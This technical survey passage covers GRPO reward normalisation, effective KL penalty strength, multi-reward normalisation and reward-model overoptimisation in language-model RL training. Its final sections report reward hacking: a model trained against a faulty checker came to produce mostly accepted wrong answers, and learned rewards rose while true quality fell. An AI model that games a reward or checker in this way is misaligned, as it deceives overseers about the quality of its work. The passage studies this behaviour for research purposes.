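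| Split | With division (σ) | Without division (σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 4–4 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 5–3 | 0.484 | 0.234 |
| 6–2 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
| 7–1 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 8–0 | 0 | 0 |

Evenly split groups have the largest multiplier in both columns, but dividing by the standard deviation narrows their lead over 7–1 groups from 2.3 times to 1.5 times. The division therefore shifts relative weight towards very easy and very hard prompts, as the criticism holds, but does not make them dominate. A prompt's influence also depends on the length of the contrast $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$, which can vary between prompts.

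Dividing by the group's standard deviation has a statistical benefit. In a group with seven right answers and one wrong one, the contrast between right and wrong answers is noisy because it depends heavily on the single wrong answer. If the gradients of individual responses vary independently and by the same amount, the division makes the update equally noisy for every group that has both right and wrong answers. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) defends the division on similar grounds, arguing that it evens out the advantages, lowers the variance of the gradient and makes training more stable.

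Whether the extra weight counts as a bias depends on the objective. For a policy with one parameter per prompt, the log odds of success, the gradient of the success rate $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which Dr. GRPO follows in large groups. GRPO follows $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. Both objectives are highest when every answer is right, but they weight prompts differently. Under Dr. GRPO, a prompt with a 5% success rate gets an update 19% as large as a prompt with a 50% success rate. Under GRPO, which includes the division, the update is 44% as large.

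Small groups weaken this effect because they often contain no right answers to hard prompts. At a 5% success rate, 66% of groups of eight are entirely wrong and have no effect on the policy. Averaged over all groups, GRPO's update for this prompt is about 25% as large as for the 50% prompt, rather than 44%. Bay and Yearick calculate that reaching 95% of the large-group update takes 69 responses at a 5% success rate and 11 at 50%.

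They also estimated the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would account for 24.7% of the total update with the division and 13.9% without it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the division raised their share only from 14.3% to 17.0%. Unanimous groups, in which every response succeeds or every response fails, are a bigger problem. With eight responses per problem, they would make up about 44% of groups, and neither method learns anything from them. DAPO discards such groups and samples more prompts to replace them.

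In the same simulation, which had 6,000 prompts and ran for 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start reached an average success rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. Some of this gap may come from step size, since σ never exceeds 0.5 and dividing by σ makes GRPO's updates at least twice as large as Dr. GRPO's at the same learning rate. Each prompt also had its own parameter, so, unlike in a language model, learning one prompt could not help or hinder learning another.

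Lopsided groups are common in real training. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (2026) counted them in a run with 512 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. At the first step, 119 of the 323 mixed groups (37%) had only one right or only one wrong answer, and at step 60, 133 of 306 did (43%). The paper proposes calculating deviations among samples of similar difficulty instead.

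### Errors in the group's baseline

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an error in the group baseline that arises before any division. Suppose the policy answers a hard prompt correctly 10% of the time, so an answer's true advantage is its reward minus 0.1. In groups of eight, 43% contain no correct answer and produce no update. The rest contain at least one, which raises their average success rate to 17.6%. Their baseline is 0.076 too high on average, so their advantages are too low by the same amount. For an easy prompt with a 90% success rate, the error is equally large in the other direction.

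If the true success rate is below 1 in 8, the baseline is too high in every mixed group of eight, because even one right answer raises it to 0.125. Dividing by the group's standard deviation does not remove the error, since the standard deviation comes from the same selected groups. Yang and colleagues prove that a similar error can occur with rewards that take any value between 0 and 1.

The paper argues that the model therefore learns too little from hard prompts and too much from easy ones. Adjusting the advantages according to each prompt's estimated difficulty improved GRPO and several variants on five sets of mathematics problems.

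Yang and colleagues' argument from bias is weaker than their results. They acknowledge that the error averages zero when unanimous groups are included. For groups of eight, the expected Dr. GRPO update is exactly 7/8 of the true policy gradient at every level of difficulty, because its advantages are always 7/8 of RLOO's. Their method may work because it deliberately gives more weight to hard prompts, rather than because it corrects a biased average.

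Hu and colleagues prove that dividing by the standard deviation introduces its own bias. An unusually high reward also raises the standard deviation, so its advantage grows less than proportionally with its distance from the mean. In a batch of 1,024 responses, one reward hardly affects the standard deviation, so the bias nearly disappears.

### Low reward variance and slow learning

The division makes the most difference when the rewards for a prompt are close together, and in that case training without it can be very slow. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

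$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

The variance is calculated over the reward model's scores for the initial policy's responses to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. If it is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. Low variance makes the gradient small and, as the proof shows, also keeps it from growing quickly later. The result applies to both the true reward and the reward used in training.

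An accurate reward model can still have this problem, because accuracy depends only on how the model ranks responses. It can rank every pair correctly while giving almost the same reward to everything the policy is likely to generate. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a model can be arbitrarily slow. Training can be much faster with a model that ranks almost every pair wrongly, as long as it gives one good response a far higher reward than any other.

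They tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. A strong existing reward model supplied the "true" reward, and they trained other reward models to imitate it from comparisons. They also made a compressed version of the true reward, which kept every ranking but reduced the differences. After they normalised all the rewards to a common scale, the variances still differed:

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
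|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned from other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned models did better than training on the true reward itself. Longer training reduced this advantage, because the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell. After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, so they do not show that accuracy is usually unhelpful.

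The experiments in the table used RLOO, which preserves the size of reward differences. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would fix slow training caused purely by compressed rewards, because normalised advantages do not change when all the rewards for a prompt move towards their mean by the same factor.

Noise limits how much group division can help when reward variance is low. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, with group division, the minimum error in a prompt's estimated gradient is inversely proportional to the reward variance. If the variance falls to a hundredth while the noise stays the same, restoring the previous minimum takes 100 times as many responses. Division also does nothing when the variance is low because success is rare. At a 1% success rate, 92% of groups of eight contain no right answer, so every advantage in them is zero whatever the divisor.

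### Head-to-head comparisons

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared three options on mathematics problems with checkable answers: dividing by the standard deviation of rewards within each group, dividing by that of the whole batch, and not dividing. All three performed similarly in runs of roughly 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours on an 8-billion-parameter model. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues adopted the batch standard deviation because it performed marginally better and had a sounder theoretical basis. They also found that normalisation mainly affects how efficiently training uses compute, not the level of performance it eventually reaches.

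*Magistral* (2025) also compared three options (group, minibatch and no normalisation) and found no significant difference in test performance or in the growth of response length. Part of this agreement is expected, because when the batch's standard deviation changes slowly, dividing the centred rewards by it is almost the same as multiplying every update by a constant, and Adam cancels most of that scaling.

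The difficulty of the data can matter more. *Part I* trained the 4 and 8 billion parameter Qwen3 base models on easy and hard mathematics problems. On easy problems, the policy soon gave consistent answers and the reward deviation fell sharply. Removing the division then made training more stable and improved accuracy. On hard problems, the deviation stayed high and removing the division made little difference. Among versions that subtracted the group mean, dividing by the batch deviation worked clearly better than dividing by the group deviation. This pattern fits the arithmetic, because a policy quickly reaches lopsided groups and a low overall deviation on easy problems.

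Hu and colleagues report larger gains for their own method:

| Test | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, with a learned reward model | 46.8 | 46.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| MATH-500 | 73.0 | 72.0 |
| AIME 2024, a harder mathematics exam | 19.0 | 21.0 |
| Mathematics with Python tools, average of five tests | 22.6 | 24.1 |

The chat result is the most relevant to learning from preferences because the reward model was trained on about 700,000 human comparisons. REINFORCE++ matched GRPO while using one response per prompt instead of GRPO's four, and its divergence from the reference model grew more slowly. RLOO, with four responses per prompt, scored 44.6. The tool-use comparison is harder to interpret because REINFORCE++ also used a different estimator for the KL penalty, k2 instead of GRPO's k3.

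In another test, Hu and colleagues trained on only 30 problems from AIME 2024. GRPO scored 95% on those problems but 0% on AIME 2025, while REINFORCE++ scored 71% and 2.5%. They interpret this as severe overfitting by GRPO. Both methods did poorly on single attempts at the new exam, so the clearer finding is that GRPO fitted the training problems more closely.

### Normalising several rewards

Many systems combine rewards, for example one for a correct answer and another for the right format. They can add the rewards and normalise the total, as GRPO usually does, or normalise each reward within the group and then add the results. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, recommend normalising each reward before adding, then normalising the sum across the batch so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards.

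Suppose the correctness reward is −3 or 3 and the format reward is 0 or 1. The table shows the advantages for a group of four responses, before GDPO's batch-wide step.

| Correctness | Format | Add, then normalise | Normalise, then add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.15 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |
| −3 | 1 | −0.82 | 0 |
| −3 | 0 | −1.15 | −2 |

Adding first gives correctness six times as much influence as format, because its rewards are six times as far apart. *Decomposer* (2026), on a model that converts symbolic music into programs, gives this kind of domination as a reason to normalise first. But in this example, normalising first gives a well-formatted wrong answer the same advantage as a badly formatted right one, so a designer who considers correctness more important has to give it a larger weight after normalisation.

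Liu, Dong and colleagues emphasise a different problem, the loss of information. With two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, if one response fails both tests, GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 (using the sample standard deviation) whether the other passes one test or both. Normalising each reward before adding them gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the other response passes both, so passing both tests counts for more than passing one.

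GDPO does not recover every distinction that GRPO loses. Liu, Dong and colleagues give an example of three responses with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 on one test and 0, 0 and 1 on another. Each response's total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. They say that GDPO's advantages would not all be zero, but the two sets of normalised rewards are exact opposites, so they also sum to zero for every response.

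A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained to use software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Add, then normalise (GRPO) | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Add, then subtract the mean only | 29.3% | 0% |
| Normalise, then add (GDPO) | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model never learned the format, probably because the format reward was too small beside the correctness reward. Group division enlarges the format signal whenever all the responses in a group are equally correct. Because it enlarges small rewards whether or not they are worth learning, it also enlarges the prediction bonus in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, where the result was harmful.

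GDPO had mixed results when the researchers trained models to answer mathematics problems correctly within 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model scored 29.4% on AIME 2024 with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, but it had scored 29.8% before this training, when most of its answers exceeded the limit. GDPO produced fewer overlong answers on every test, while GRPO was slightly more accurate on several tests with larger models. Verma, who trained models on one or a few GPUs, lists GDPO as an idea that failed.

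Changing the reward weights often had little effect. For example, halving the weight on length barely changed how many of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers exceeded the length limit. In GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation is a likely cause. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, their rewards differ only in the length term, and the division cancels that term's weight completely.

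Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. The 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO. The share of overlong answers also rose, to 29.2% with GRPO and 12.3% with GDPO. Changing the reward improved accuracy about as much as changing the order of normalisation did. Li and colleagues avoid the question of order by multiplying their quality and diversity rewards, so rescaling either one rescales the whole product and leaves the balance between them unchanged.

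## How reward scale sets the real strength of the penalty

A KL coefficient β of 0.1 charges the policy 0.1 units of reward for each nat of divergence, so its real strength depends on how much a unit of reward is worth. If a program divides the reward by σ before subtracting the penalty, the objective is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r]}{\sigma} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} \;=\; \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\sigma\,\mathrm{KL}\Big).$$

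Multiplying an objective by a positive constant does not change which policy maximises it. Training with coefficient β on the reward divided by its standard deviation σ therefore has the same optimum as training with coefficient βσ on the raw reward, so βσ is the effective penalty in the reward model's original units. If σ is 4 and β is 0.1, the effective penalty is 0.4. A policy that diverges from the reference model by 10 nats must then gain 4 raw units of reward to offset the penalty, compared with 1 unit if the reward had not been divided.

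In the three-answer example (reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, rewards of 0, 1 and 3), the best policy at β = 1 gives answer C 59% of the time and has a KL divergence of 0.77 nats from the reference. Doubling the rewards raises these figures to 93% and 1.95 nats, although the ranking of the answers and β are unchanged.

Published values of β are hard to compare because their units depend on the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.03 to 0.1, measured in standard deviations of the reward, while Ouyang and colleagues used 0.01 to 0.02 without fixing the reward's scale.

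### The argument that normalisation is redundant

Jiacheng Liu's blog post *The embarrassing redundancy of reward whitening and reward normalization in PPO* argues that other settings can reproduce the effect of two common ways of rescaling rewards. Reward whitening rescales the token rewards after the KL penalty is subtracted, giving them a standard deviation of 1 within the batch while keeping their mean. Reward normalisation rescales only the reward model's score, before the penalty is subtracted.

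The argument about whitening has four steps.

1. Whitening replaces each token reward $r_t$ with $w\,r_t + b$, using the same $w$ and $b$ for the whole batch.
2. The return from any token onwards is a sum of token rewards, so whitening multiplies it by $w$ and shifts it.
3. If the value network learns the same multiplication and shift, the shift cancels and every advantage becomes $w$ times what it was.
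4. PPO programs usually rescale the advantages in each batch anyway, which removes $w$ from the policy's update. A different coefficient on the value network's loss makes up for $w$ there.

Normalisation changes the score from $R$ to $wR + b$ but does not change the penalty. If the developer also multiplies β by $w$, each token reward becomes $w$ times its old value, with $b$ added to the last one.

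This is a sound argument that a developer could do without normalisation by choosing another β, but it doesn't show that normalisation is harmless to add. With a raw standard deviation of 4, $w$ is 0.25, so a developer satisfied with β = 0.1 on raw rewards needs β = 0.025 after normalising. Leaving β at 0.1 makes the penalty four times as strong relative to the reward.

### Where β cannot absorb the rescaling

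Whitening shifts every token's reward, which causes trouble when responses vary in length. Suppose a batch contains responses of about 100 tokens, the scores have a mean and a standard deviation of 1, and the penalties are negligible. The token rewards then have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.14. Whitening multiplies them by 7.1 and shifts them by −0.061. A response that runs 100 tokens longer than expected loses 6.1, nearly as much as it would lose if its score were one standard deviation lower. Jiacheng Liu suggests in a footnote that the value network can learn roughly how many tokens remain. But it can only predict the average, and a response shorter than predicted still gets a higher advantage, so the policy has an incentive to write shorter responses. If the average score were negative, the incentive would be to write longer ones.

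The reward statistics may also change during training, in which case running normalisation changes the effective penalty without the developer choosing it. If the policy's rewards become less varied and σ falls from 2 to 0.5, the effective penalty falls to a quarter of its initial value once the running estimate has adjusted. A developer could reproduce this with a schedule for β, but not with a fixed β.

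Standard deviations estimated from small samples are noisy. For normally distributed rewards, the estimate from $n$ samples typically has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2n}$. That is 3% for a batch of 512, which is small enough for the argument to hold, but 25% for a group of eight.

The redundancy argument is weakest when σ differs between prompts, because no single β can reproduce that variation. GRPO computes a separate σ for each prompt by design.

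### The order of normalisation and penalty

Whether a program normalises before or after it brings in the penalty decides which of these problems it has.

| Order of operations | Effective penalty |
|---|---|
| Subtract the penalty, then whiten across the batch | β for every prompt |
| Normalise the score across the batch, then subtract the penalty | βσ for every prompt |
| Divide by each group's σ, then add the penalty to the loss (GRPO) | βσ, with a different σ for each prompt |
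| Subtract the penalty, then divide by each group's σ | β within a prompt, but the penalty alters σ |

Whitening after the penalty is subtracted rescales reward and penalty together, so their ratio stays the same, ignoring the shift. GRPO divides only the reward by its standard deviation, so the effective penalty, in the original reward units, is β times that standard deviation. At β = 0.1, this is 0.2 for a prompt whose rewards have a standard deviation of 2, and 0.01 for one with a standard deviation of 0.1. If one response has a reward 0.1 higher than another and the penalty is fixed at those values, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the higher-reward response over the other by $e^{0.5}$, or 1.6, for the first prompt and by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, for the second. The penalty therefore restrains the policy less on the second prompt, where the reward differences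 may be entirely error if the reward model's errors are around 0.1.

*Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a model to plan vehicle trajectories, points out that developers tuned β while GRPO was dividing by the standard deviation of rewards, which at least doubles the weight of rewards between 0 and 1. If they remove the division and keep the same β, the penalty can dominate and suppress learning. Comparisons of GRPO with undivided variants at the same nonzero β therefore change both the normalisation and the relative strength of the penalty. *Plan-R1* replaces the division with a fixed scaling constant, which restores the balance while scaling every prompt's rewards equally.

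*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* tested subtracting the penalty from the reward before dividing by the group's standard deviation, which seems to keep the ratio of reward to penalty fixed. Training collapsed on all three Qwen3 models tested, with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters. Runs with the penalty in the loss did not collapse. The paper attributes the collapse to the penalty changing the standard deviation, which distorts GRPO's usual objective of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$.

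The collapse may have a simpler cause. When every response in a group is right, the rewards differ only in their penalties. Suppose four right answers have log ratios totalling 1, 2, 3 and 4 nats. At β = 0.01, their rewards are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, and normalising them gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. At β = 0.0001, the advantages are the same. β cancels, so the penalty produces full-size updates however small the developer made it. In a group with two right and two wrong answers, the same penalties would barely affect the advantages. The paper lists β only for its own method, at 0.01, so a badly chosen value could also have contributed to the collapse, though a smaller one would not have helped in groups where the answers were all right or all wrong.

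The paper's method computes the GRPO advantage from the reward alone, then subtracts β times the sum of the log ratios from the current token to the end of the response. This penalises early tokens for the later drift they lead to, and the penalty does not affect σ. The effective penalty still varies between prompts. On the 30-billion-parameter model, the share of AIME 2025 problems solved at least once in 16 attempts was 45% with this method, 22% with the penalty in the loss and 27% with no penalty. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the share was 42% with this method and 51% with the penalty in the loss.

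### Pass-or-fail rewards

For rewards of 0 and 1, σ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, work out how far the optimal policy drifts once division has removed this factor. Let $\tilde r$ be the standardised reward, with mean 0 and variance 1. The optimum is the initial policy times $e^{\tilde r/\beta}/Z$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{init}}\,\|\,\pi^*) = \ln Z = \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\tilde r/\beta}\big] = \frac{1}{2\beta^2} + O(\beta^{-3}).$$

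The leading term does not contain $p$, so standardising gives easy, medium and hard prompts the same drift, to a first approximation. For raw rewards the term would be $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$, which makes the drift about five times smaller at a success rate of 5% than at 50%.

The approximation holds only for large β. It also assumes that the reward is strictly pass or fail, that the success rate is neither 0 nor 1, and that training reaches the exact optimum. The table compares the leading term with the exact value of $\ln Z$, in nats.

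| β | Leading term | Success rate 5% | Success rate 50% | Success rate 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.54 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 40.6 | 9.3 | 2.2 |

At β = 0.1, which is already high for GRPO, the drift depends heavily on the success rate. The formula gives the divergence from the initial policy to the optimum, the reverse of the usual order. In the usual order, the drift cannot exceed $\ln(1/p)$, or 3.0 nats at a success rate of 5%, because the policy can at most stop giving wrong answers.

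The paper's experiments do not test the formula, because its GRPO runs used a KL coefficient of zero. Removing the division lowered average accuracy from 65.8% to 64.6%, but a change in the effective penalty cannot explain this drop, since the runs had no KL penalty.

### The policy GRPO converges to

So far σ has been a fixed number, but in GRPO it depends on the policy, which changes in response. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, look for policies at which this process comes to rest. Ignoring PPO's limit on updates and assuming large groups, they find that such a policy satisfies

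$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1 - \dfrac{r(y)-\bar r}{\beta\sigma}},$$

where $\bar r$ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under $\pi$ itself. They call βσ the effective regularisation constant and note that it shrinks as the policy concentrates on one answer. The formula is a fraction instead of the usual exponential because GRPO's k3 loss term penalises the swapped divergence.

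The size of the rewards drops out. In the three-answer example with β = 1, the formula gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.24, 0.18 and 0.58, and it gives the same result if the rewards are 0, 10 and 30. With only two answers, even the size of the gap is irrelevant. Vojnovic and Yun show that the better answer ends with a probability of at least

$$\frac{1}{1+\beta^2},$$

provided the reference model gives it any chance at all. At β = 0.04, once the default in a popular training library, that is 99.8%. Suppose the reference model considers two answers equally likely and one has a reward 0.01 higher. Ordinary RLHF with β = 0.04 would choose the better one 56% of the time at its optimum. GRPO would choose it more than 99.9% of the time. If a learned reward model produced that gap of 0.01 by chance, the limiting policy would be almost certain of an arbitrary choice.

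Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studies pass-or-fail rewards with the KL divergence in its usual order. In each round, the policy moves all the way to the optimum for rewards that the previous policy's statistics have standardised. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the success rate $p_n$ after round $n$ follows

$$\ln\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{1}{\beta\,\sigma_{n-1}}, \qquad \sigma_{n-1} = \sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}.$$

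The log odds of success rise above the reference model's by one over the effective penalty. With β = 1 and a reference success rate of 10%, the rate goes to 76%, then 53%, then 45%, where it settles. It overshoots because σ is small at first, so the penalty is weak. The penalty strengthens as right and wrong answers become equally common. Mroueh proves that any fixed point lies above the reference model's success rate, whatever β is, but the rate may not settle at one. With β = 5 and a reference rate of 0.1%, it jumps to about 35%, falls back to 0.15% and keeps oscillating.

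The theory predicts almost perfect success at commonly used values of β. Since σ is at most 0.5, setting β = 0.1 multiplies the reference model's odds of success by at least $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. Mroueh trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on grade-school mathematics with this β, and the average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5% in one pass through the data, far short of the predicted limit. Success rates on some prompts oscillated, as the recursion allows, and those on prompts the model never solved hardly changed.

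*PrAg-PO* (2026) gives another reason not to read these limits as forecasts. In its GRPO runs, β = 0.04 delayed a collapse but gave much lower accuracy, because the policy stayed too close to the base model. Vojnovic and Yun's limit suggests that the same β would have a negligible effect. Both results can be right, since a penalty that is weak at the final optimum may still slow the policy throughout training.

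*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a different failure in a toy model that chooses each token from the previous one alone and cannot represent the ideal policy. At β = 0.02, the trained policy's outputs were valid 99.6% of the time but varied very little. On a scale from 0 to 1, this policy was 0.70 away from the ideal one, while another policy the model could represent was only 0.36 away.

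A low effective penalty can reduce the variety of answers even when training reaches the optimum. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that when regularisation is weak and all correct answers earn equal rewards, one kind of answer usually dominates the optimal policy. Equal rewards preserve the reference model's probability ratios, so if that model gives one correct proof nine times the probability of another, the optimal policy does too, at any β. Making the two equally likely would take an extra reward of β ln 9 for the rarer proof, or 0.22 at β = 0.1. The paper reports that small changes to the rewards improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that generate molecules.

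Errors in the reward also change where training converges. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with a checker that sometimes misjudges answers. Without a penalty, the share of bad answers goes to 0 or 1, depending on how reliable the checker is. With any positive penalty coefficient β, the share has a single stable point between 0 and 1, which can be very close to 1 if the checker is unreliable and β is small.

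### Fixing the drift instead of β

Since β means little without the reward scale, a developer can choose how far the policy should drift and let the program find β. Ziegler and colleagues did this in some experiments to make runs easier to compare. Their controller compares the measured divergence with a target and adjusts β in proportion to the error:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t).$$

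Suppose the target KL divergence from the reference model is 8 nats, the policy is at 10 nats and β is 0.15. The relative error is 0.25, which the controller clips to 0.2. With a gain of 0.1, β rises by 2% to 0.153. If the policy were at 7 nats, the error would be −0.125 and β would fall to 0.148. No update can change β by more than 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. This limit stops a noisy measurement from destabilising training, but it also lets the policy overshoot the target when the reward scale changes suddenly.

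Choosing β to meet a drift target makes the trained policy independent of the reward's scale. In the three-answer example, a target of 0.77 nats gives β = 1 with the original rewards and β = 2 with the doubled ones, and the policy answers C 59% of the time in both cases. Practitioners therefore do not need to search for β again after retraining the reward model or changing its normalisation.

The developer still has to choose the target, and the right number of nats depends on the task and on response length. Eight nats over Ziegler and colleagues' 24-token continuations is 0.33 nats per token, but over 500 tokens it is 0.016. The target is also an average over prompts, so a policy can meet it by moving very far from the reference model on a few prompts and hardly at all on the rest. In GRPO, the controller would scale every prompt's effective penalty by the same factor, so the twentyfold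 difference between prompts in the earlier example would remain.

A fixed divergence target can also force the policy to drift from the reference model when it has nothing left to gain. If the real differences between responses disappear and the remaining reward differences are a tenth as large, a fixed β holds the policy closer to the reference model. A controller with a fixed target lowers β to about a tenth of its value to keep the divergence on target, so the policy moves just as far to exploit whatever differences remain, including the reward model's errors.

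*GuirlVG* (2025), which trains a model to locate items on a computer screen, instead multiplies β by each response's reward as a fraction of the maximum, so a response with half the maximum reward gets half the penalty. It does this on the theory that high-reward responses are most likely to lead to overoptimisation. This worked better than the fixed values of β it tested. However, the rule needs a reward with a known maximum, which a reward model fitted to comparisons does not provide, and it does not control how far the policy drifts.

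## Whether the KL penalty prevents exploitation of the reward model

Developers use the KL penalty mainly because reward models make mistakes. The argument that it protects against those mistakes has three steps:

1. The reward model is reliable on the kind of responses that the reference model writes, because people compared responses like these.
2. A policy with a small KL divergence from the reference model still writes mostly responses of this kind.
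3. Such a policy therefore cannot gain much by exploiting the reward model's errors.

The argument also assumes that the reference model behaves acceptably. The argument's weak point is that it relies on the reward model's average accuracy and the policy's average divergence from the reference model. A reward model can be accurate on average but badly wrong about rare responses, and a policy can have a small average divergence while making a few rare responses thousands of times more probable.

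### Errors on ordinary responses

A model can sometimes exploit a reward without producing unusual responses. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a language model with GRPO against a checker that accepted some wrong answers. Before training, the checker accepted 69.5% of the model's test answers, and 30.5% were correct. After 20 rounds and 320 sampled responses, it accepted 99.4%, and 2.2% were correct. All five random seeds showed the same pattern.

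Wrong answers that were accepted made up 39% of the starting model's output. If that share were the same for every prompt, a policy could produce only such answers with a KL divergence from the starting model of ln(1/0.39), or 0.94 nats. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 6 to 10 nats in their style tasks, so a typical KL budget would not rule out this policy.

A penalty with a fixed β limits exploitation somewhat better. The optimal policy keeps the reference model's probability ratios among answers with equal rewards, so wrong answers would stay at 56% of the accepted ones instead of rising to 98%, but they would not fall either. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training with little or no penalty made exploits rarer than in the base model. Raising β to 0.3 removed that improvement, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. In other settings exploits took over completely, and a pull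 towards the base model would have helped.

### Overoptimisation curves

As optimisation against a learned reward model continues, output quality often rises before it falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to supply the "gold" reward and label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models' scores by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

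If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

with different constants $a$ and $b$ for each method. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. The best-of-n curve returns to it at four times. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so quality fell more slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000 (10 nats).

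Gao and colleagues did most of their runs without a KL penalty. When they added one, the gold reward at any given KL divergence did not change. The penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping early would, and widened the gap between the learned and gold rewards. They warn that these results may be sensitive to training settings.

Their experiments also cast doubt on KL divergence as a measure of exploitation. Reinforcement learning increased divergence far more than best-of-n did for the same amount of optimisation. A policy can also diverge further without any effect on either reward, and a well-aimed change that adds little divergence can alter its behaviour substantially.

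Later measurements mostly agree. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold reward. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raised β from 0.01 to 0.1 and got a lower learned reward but a higher win rate. They compared runs of the same length, so early stopping would produce the same result.

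*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that GRPO's answers became shorter as β decreased, and some contained no reasoning. The paper attributes this to GRPO's per-response averaging. Giving more weight to the format reward also countered the effect. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a larger β kept a 1-billion-parameter policy closer to its reference model but limited exploration. The paper argues that the penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction. Its own method, which suppresses updates where the reward model seems unreliable, reached a higher peak. Resetting the reference model may also improve the trade-off, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

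The most recent revision asks how much divergence a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that if true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy's average gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

$K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. For any positive $t$, $K$ limits the gain to at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. Choosing $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ minimises this bound, giving $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which allows a gain of up to 2σ at 2 nats and 4σ at 8 nats.

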